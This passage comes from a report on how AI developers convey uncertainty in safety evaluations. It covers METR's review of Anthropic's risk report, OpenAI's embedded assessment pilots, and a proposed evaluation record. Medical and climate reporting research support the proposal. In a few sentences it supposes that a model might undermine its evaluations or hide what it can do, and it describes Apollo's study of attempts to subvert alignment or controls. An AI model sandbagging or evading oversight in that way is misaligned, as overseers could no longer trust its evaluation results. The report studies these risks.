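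METR has already used its right to publish to restore some uncertainty that Anthropic left out. One condition in Anthropic's threshold for automated research is a doubling in the speed of AI progress. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic wrote in its public risk report in August that AI had sped up its work considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below 2 and thought it more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

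The public wording was consistent with Anthropic's best guess, but it left out the possibility that the guess was wrong where that mattered most for the threshold. Brinsa reports that METR used figures from the private version to calculate that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the reviewers agreed that catastrophic risk from the models in use in mid-July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the early-warning threshold. The review appeared in November, almost three months after the risk report.

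OpenAI's agreements cover narrower projects. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four partners: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. They can publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays. The projects examine alignment, safeguards and monitoring, so they won't directly check OpenAI's biological or cyber scores. Their findings could still affect how much readers trust those scores, because a model that tries to undermine its evaluations might also hide what it can do.

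Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a six-person team that will spend four months at OpenAI. The team will study, among other things, whether OpenAI's evaluations can elicit a model's attempts to subvert its alignment or controls, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind those attempts. OpenAI agreed that Apollo can publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work. Apollo can therefore tell readers if the team lacks access to something important. Without that information, readers might mistake a limited search for a reassuring result.

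Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, has a six-week project to review OpenAI's internal alignment evaluations. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* set out in advance what the lab planned to assess and expected to publish. Readers can compare that plan with the eventual report and ask about anything missing.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside researchers "employee level" access. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agreed that it fell short of the promise but praised the choice of partners and pointed out that nobody had forced OpenAI to run it.

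### How far each requirement reaches

The table shows what each standard, law or agreement requires or allows at three stages. Of these, only California's and New York's laws could penalise a company for a misleading launch post.

| Standard, law or agreement | Evaluation section | Threshold decision | Public summary | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STREAM | Uncertainty measure, number of runs, elicitation methods | What would have changed the verdict, time for review, disagreements | Nothing | None |
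| Audit Cards and AEF-1 | Conditions under which evaluators worked | Nothing | Nothing | None |
| International network's guide | Uncertainty measure, elicitation records | Outside its scope | Nothing | None |
| NIST guidance | Statistical methods and draft testing practices | Nothing | Nothing | None |
| Canadian guidance | Intervals that allow for the choice of questions, test settings, conflicts of interest | The purpose and context the test should inform | Limits on interpretation, without hazardous details | None |
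| Industry reporting tiers | Statistical power in public, elicitation details for trusted experts | Risk level in public, detailed interpretation for trusted experts | Main findings and limitations | None |
| EU Code of Practice | State-of-the-art elicitation, reported to the AI Office | Safety margin and conditions that would undo the verdict, reported to the AI Office | Summary where necessary | Fines under the AI Act |
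| California's SB 53 | Published summary of assessments and results | Published method for assessing thresholds | No materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk | Up to $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 2027 | Similar to California | Similar to California | Similar to California | Up to $1 million, then $3 million |
| METR's agreement with Anthropic | Evidence, subject to redaction | Public disagreement with the company's verdict | METR's own conclusions and the fact of any redaction | Voluntary agreement |
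| OpenAI's embedded pilots | Findings on alignment tests, subject to redaction and delay | No direct role | Apollo can explain the limits of its access | Voluntary agreements |

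## What would a report that kept uncertainty visible contain?

A company could prevent most of the losses described so far with about a page of information for each test that matters to a threshold decision. The table sets out a minimum record. Existing standards call for most of these items, but none requires the executive summary to repeat the company's stated level of confidence. The last column shows what supports each item. The experiments cited there come from medicine, journalism and chart design, so they are only indirect evidence about AI evaluations.

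| Item in the record | Loss it prevents | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Number of questions, and of runs per question | Readers can't calculate an interval, or mistake repeated runs for extra questions | Statistical theory |
| An interval, with its level and method | The score looks exact | Experiments on how people read charts |
| Elicitation effort and the estimated gap | Readers take the score as the most the model can do | Reasoned proposal, though researchers have measured large gaps |
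| A decision rule fixed before the test | The company can choose whichever reading of the result suits it | Reasoned proposal, following clinical trials |
| The result under other assumptions | One doubtful choice settles the verdict without readers knowing | Reasoned proposal, following clinical trials |
| Dissent, with reasons | A divided team looks unanimous | Reasoned proposal, with a precedent in intelligence analysis |
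| A confidence statement, repeated in the summary | The doubt stays in the body of the report | Experiments and observational studies of summaries and press releases |

The elicitation entry should state the token budget and the weeks of work, and estimate how many points a better setup would add. None of these numbers describes a technique, so publishing them would give attackers little help. However, an attacker who reads that better tools would add 20 points learns that the effort is worthwhile. In that case, the company could publish only whether the added points would change the verdict. If it has no estimate, it should write "not estimated" so that readers know the score may be too low.

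The decision rule has to cover unclear results. Otherwise a company could delay safeguards by calling a high score inconclusive and promising a better test later. Doubts about a test can be reasonable, as Anthropic's were about its manipulation test, so the company needs to decide in advance how to handle them. One simple rule is to apply the safeguards until a better test shows that the model doesn't need them, which also gives the company a reason to resolve the doubt quickly.

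A fixed rule could also tie a company to a test that turns out to be bad. Medical researchers have the same problem when a trial doesn't go as planned. CONSORT, the main checklist for reporting clinical trials, lets them change their plans. Its latest version, *CONSORT 2025 statement* (Hopewell, Chan and colleagues, 2025), asks them to report any important change made after the trial began, including any unplanned analysis, and to give the reason. A company could likewise change its decision rule and report what it changed and why.

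### The same result reported twice

In the invented virology test from earlier, a model gets 23 of 33 questions right, and the company's policy requires stronger safeguards at 80%. Suppose the graders disagreed about two of the answers they marked wrong. The testers spent two weeks on prompts and tools, and they think a better setup could add up to 10 points. Before the test, the company judged that missing a model above the threshold would be 20 times as bad as a false alarm, so its rule is to add safeguards if there is more than about a 5% chance that the model is above the threshold.

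That chance depends on which doubts turn out to matter. For the figures below, we again assume that every possible true rate was equally likely before the test.

| Assumption | Chance that the model is above the threshold |
|---|---|
| The graders were right and no setup would do better | 6% |
| The two disputed answers count as correct | 23% |
| A better setup would add 5 points | 21% |
| A better setup would add 10 points | 45% |

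The next table follows the result through the six stages, once as a bare score and once with the full record.

| Stage | Bare score | With the record |
|---|---|---|
| Runs | 23 correct answers | 33 questions, one answer to each, two marks in dispute |
| Aggregate score | 70% | 70%, with a 95% Wilson interval from 53% to 83% |
| Model report | "The model scored 70% on our virology test" | Adds the two weeks of elicitation, the estimated gap of 0 to 10 points and the table of assumptions |
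| Threshold decision | Below 80%, so no new safeguards | A chance of 6% to 45%, so the rule requires safeguards; one reviewer of five dissents because the questions test only recall |
| Executive summary | "Below our virology threshold" | "May be above our virology threshold (6% to 45%, weak evidence)" |
| Public statement | See below | See below |

With only the bare score, the company would announce that its new model scored below the level at which it requires stronger virology safeguards. If it had the record, it would instead say that it could not rule out dangerous virology skills, put the chance at 6% to 45% on weak evidence, and was therefore releasing the model with stronger safeguards.

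Both statements are accurate, and they describe the same 33 answers. The decisions differ because the company in the second case had a rule that used the uncertainty. The record doesn't always lead to more safeguards. With a cut-off of 17%, the first row of the assumptions table would have supported adding no new safeguards, while the other three would have supported adding them. Anyone summarizing the results honestly would have had to say that the verdict depended on the grading and the elicitation gap.

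Critics argue that intervals give false precision when bias is the larger problem, and the example partly supports this. If the model had answered 230 of 330 questions correctly, the chance in the first row would fall almost to zero, but in the last row it would still be about 44%. This is a good reason to publish the interval together with the elicitation gap and the other assumptions. Leaving the interval out would hide the one part of the uncertainty the company can calculate.

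The words "weak evidence" in the confidence statement come from a practice in risk science, the study of how to assess and communicate risks. Wilson, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation*, recommend giving a range of probabilities and then rating the knowledge behind it as strong, moderate or weak. A range of 25% to 50%, for example, means the assessor thinks the event is at least as likely as getting two heads in two coin tosses and at most as likely as getting heads in one. They found that 75% of results in studies of AI hiring tools came without any estimate of variability. They propose an AI Risk Report Card to fix this, but nobody has yet tested whether it helps its readers.

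### What improved reporting in medicine

Medical journals have tried to improve reporting since CONSORT appeared in 1996. *Does use of the CONSORT Statement impact the completeness of reporting* (Turner, Shamseer and colleagues, 2012) reviewed 50 studies covering 16,604 trials. Trials in journals that endorsed CONSORT were reported more completely on 25 of 27 measures, and five of these differences were statistically significant. For instance, articles in endorsing journals were 61% more likely to explain adequately how the researchers had chosen the number of participants.

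Hopewell and colleagues accept that nobody can prove CONSORT caused the improvement. None of the 50 studies was a randomised experiment, and journals that endorse a checklist may also have stricter editors. Reporting remained incomplete even in the journals that endorsed CONSORT, partly because many did little to enforce it.

A later experiment helps explain why a checklist alone may achieve little. In *Effect of an editorial intervention to improve the completeness of reporting*, Blanco, Schroter and colleagues (2020) studied 24 manuscripts submitted to the journal BMJ Open. All the authors had already filled in the CONSORT checklist, but their manuscripts adequately reported fewer than five of eight core items on average. For a randomly chosen half of the manuscripts, a researcher who knew CONSORT well checked the eight items and sent the authors specific requests. After revision, these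 manuscripts adequately reported an average of 1.43 more items than those in the other group (95% interval 0.31 to 2.58).

Blanco and colleagues also report how their result changes under other assumptions. The journal rejected six of the manuscripts before they could be revised, so the researchers had to assume final scores for them. The estimated benefit of the expert check ranges from 0.03 items under the least favourable assumptions to 2.62 under the most favourable. The researchers consider the worst case very unlikely and explain why, but reporting the range lets readers see how much the estimate depends on the six missing scores.

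A less demanding approach did not clearly improve reporting. Speich, Mann and colleagues (2023), in *Reminding Peer Reviewers of Reporting Guideline Items to Improve Completeness*, emailed peer reviewers a list of the ten most important and poorly reported items and asked them to check for these. The published articles adequately reported 69.3% of the items, compared with 66.6% when reviewers got no email (95% interval for the difference, −2.6 to 8.0 points). In a parallel experiment with trial protocols, the figures were 46.1% and 45.6%.

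AI companies should probably assign one knowledgeable person outside the evaluation team to check the record and send back specific requests. A general instruction to report uncertainty may change very little.

Most of the minimum record should be quick to fill in, because the evaluators already know how many questions they asked and which settings they used. In Blanco's experiment, the check took 87 minutes per manuscript on average, and every author who had the chance to revise met the journal's deadline. Estimating the elicitation gap can take weeks of extra testing, so a company worried about delaying a release could write "not estimated" and count that as a reason for caution in its decision rule.

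### How people read an interval

Arawjo warns that many readers treat the end of an interval as a sharp cutoff. In *Can visualization alleviate dichotomous thinking?*, Helske, Helske and colleagues (2020) measured this habit in 113 researchers who use statistics in their work. Participants saw invented results about a drug's effect on body weight and used a slider from 0 to 1 to rate their confidence that the effect was real.

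When the participants saw the results as ordinary interval charts, their confidence dropped by 0.29 around the usual cut-off for statistical significance, although the evidence had barely changed. The drop was about half as large, 0.15, with gradient plots, which fade beyond the 95% interval, and violin plots, which are wider where the true value is more plausible. Experts in statistics and machine learning had the largest drops.

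In a second experiment, 37 researchers compared two groups, and no design produced a clear cliff. The sample was small, but Helske and colleagues suggest that the problem may be worse when people compare an estimate with a fixed value. If they are right, the cliff matters most in comparisons like the one between an evaluation result and a capability threshold.

Arawjo's version of the gradient plot, in *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors*, is easy to draw with any method of calculating intervals. The bar is solid across the 95% interval, fades to 20% opacity at the edge of the 99% interval, and almost disappears at the edge of the 99.9% interval. For the invented virology test, the bar would be solid from 53% to 83% and fade out at about 41% and 88%. A reader would see that the 80% threshold falls within the solid part.

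The design comes from *Error Bars Considered Harmful* (Correll and Gleicher, 2014), which reports three experiments with 240 people recruited online. In one, participants saw a poll result and a possible election outcome, and predicted whether the candidate would do better or worse than that outcome. Their predictions followed the poll in 88.5% of trials with a gradient plot and 83.2% with a bar chart and error bars. People using bar charts also thought outcomes inside the bar were more likely than outcomes equally far above its top.

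Moving the margin of error off the chart had a much larger effect. In another experiment, all participants could read the margin of error in text below the chart, but only half also saw it drawn as error bars. Those with error bars followed the poll in 91.6% of trials, compared with only 62.2% for those without. Yet those without error bars were more confident, at 5.4 on a seven-point scale compared with 4.9.

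Researchers often separate scores from their intervals because tables full of ranges are hard to read. For example, *How Prompts Move Language Model Behavior* (2025) gives only the scores in its main text "to keep the experimental results readable" and puts the intervals in an appendix. *Beyond Single-Turn Confidence* (2026), a study of how to estimate whether AI agents will succeed, has a better compromise. It flags columns of results in which an interval is too wide for the highest score to be a clear winner. A model report could similarly flag any score whose interval crosses a threshold.

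Correll and Gleicher did not test real decisions, and they found no clear reason to prefer gradient plots to violin plots. Other designs may work better for some questions. For example, Hullman, Resnick and Adar, in *Hypothetical Outcome Plots Outperform Error Bars and Violin Plots*, used an animation that shows one possible result after another, so viewers can count how often one option beats the other. Judging by the size of the effects, though, a company would gain more from adding the interval to the chart than from choosing the best style.

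### Words for probability

Climate scientists and intelligence analysts also have to report judgements that no single test can settle. Besides the probability terms mentioned earlier, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) rates confidence separately, from very low to very high, based on the quality of the evidence and how far experts agree.

People don't read the IPCC's probability terms as it intends. Budescu, Por and colleagues (2014), in *The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world*, tested readers in 24 countries and found that they took the terms to mean probabilities closer to 50% than the official definitions. Someone who reads that a disaster is "very unlikely" will tend to think it more probable than the IPCC meant. When the researchers printed the numerical range beside each term, readers' interpretations moved closer to the definitions.

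Printing a probability range next to phrases such as Anthropic's "very unlikely" would prevent readers from attaching different odds to the same words. In 1951, an official American intelligence estimate called a Soviet attack on Yugoslavia "a serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who oversaw such estimates at the CIA, later asked the colleagues who had agreed on that phrase what odds they had in mind. Their answers ranged from 20% to 80%. American intelligence agencies now have a standard scale, but it differs from the IPCC's. "Very unlikely" means 5% to 20% on the agencies' scale and 0% to 10% on the IPCC's.

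Dissent can also disappear between versions of a report, as it did with the agencies' October 2002 estimate of Iraq's weapons programmes. The classified version recorded the Air Force intelligence director's objection to the claim that Iraq was developing drones mainly to deliver chemical and biological weapons. The public version left out this objection and many of the other caveats. In 2004, the Senate Intelligence Committee concluded that removing the caveats had misrepresented the agencies' judgements to the public.

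This case shows that a dissent recorded in a full report can disappear from the public version, though one case can't show that publishing dissent leads to better decisions. A company could reduce the pressure on individual employees by reporting how many people dissented and why, without naming them.

Admitting doubt may reduce people's trust less than some companies fear. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) reports five experiments with 5,780 people, including readers of the BBC News website. Participants noticed the uncertainty, but their trust in the numbers and in the source fell only slightly, and mostly when the researchers expressed the uncertainty in words instead of as a numerical range. The topics included immigration and global warming, so people might react more strongly to a company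 that can't rule out that its own product is dangerous. But if the evidence for safety is weak, some loss of trust is appropriate.

### Keeping the doubt in the summary

The executive summary of a model report is much like the abstract of a medical journal article. In *Misrepresentation of Randomized Controlled Trials in Press Releases and News Coverage* (2012), Yavchitz, Boutron and colleagues examined the abstracts of 70 trials and the press releases about them. They looked for "spin", wording that emphasises a treatment's benefits more than the results justify. Spin appeared in 26 of the 28 press releases for trials whose abstract had spin in its conclusion, and in only 7 of the other 42. Assessors who read the full articles judged 38 of the treatments beneficial, but those who read the press releases judged 55 beneficial.

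This comparison doesn't prove that abstracts cause spin in press releases, because an enthusiastic research team might influence both. But experimental evidence suggests that a summary's wording affects expert readers. *‘Spin’ in published biomedical literature*, a systematic review, describes a randomised trial in which cancer researchers read abstracts with or without spin. Those who read the versions with spin rated the treatment 0.71 points more beneficial (95% interval 0.07 to 1.35) and the reported trial 0.59 points less rigorous. They seem to have noticed that something was wrong but still overrated the treatment.

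*Exaggerations and Caveats in Press Releases and Health-Related Science News* (Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues, 2016) found no sign in 996 press releases that caveats put journalists off, although press officers often assume they do. If a release included a caveat about cause and effect, the odds that a news story would include one were 9.5 times higher. Journalists covered 48% of the releases that qualified their health advice and 56% of those that did not, a difference that chance could easily explain with only 29 releases in the first group.

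*Claims of causality in health news* (Adams, Challenger and colleagues, 2019) reports an experiment with 312 press releases from nine British press offices. The researchers randomly chose about half of the releases and suggested adding a sentence to each on whether the study could show cause and effect. Such statements appeared in 15% of the news stories based on these releases and 10% of those based on the others, a difference that may be due to chance. Press offices could reject the suggestions, and some releases already contained such a sentence, which would have weakened any effect. When the researchers instead grouped the releases by whether they actually contained such a sentence, the figures were 20% for those that did and 0% for those that didn't, but this comparison is not randomised. News coverage was similar in the randomised groups, at 53% and 56%.

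Even in the more favourable comparison, four out of five news stories left the statement out. Adams and colleagues had more success with the main claim. For a random half of the releases, they suggested wording the headline and main claim to match the evidence, for example by using "may" when a study showed only a correlation. News headlines then matched the evidence 56% of the time, compared with 52% for the other releases, a small but statistically significant difference. When the releases were grouped by whether their wording actually matched the evidence, the figures were 60% and 32%.

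A company that wants the public to know about its doubt should therefore state it in the main claim rather than in a separate caveat. If an editor cut everything after the first clause of the invented company's announcement, readers would still learn that the company "could not rule out" dangerous virology skills. If the company had written "the model scored below our threshold" and mentioned the small number of questions in a separate sentence, the same cut would leave only the reassurance.
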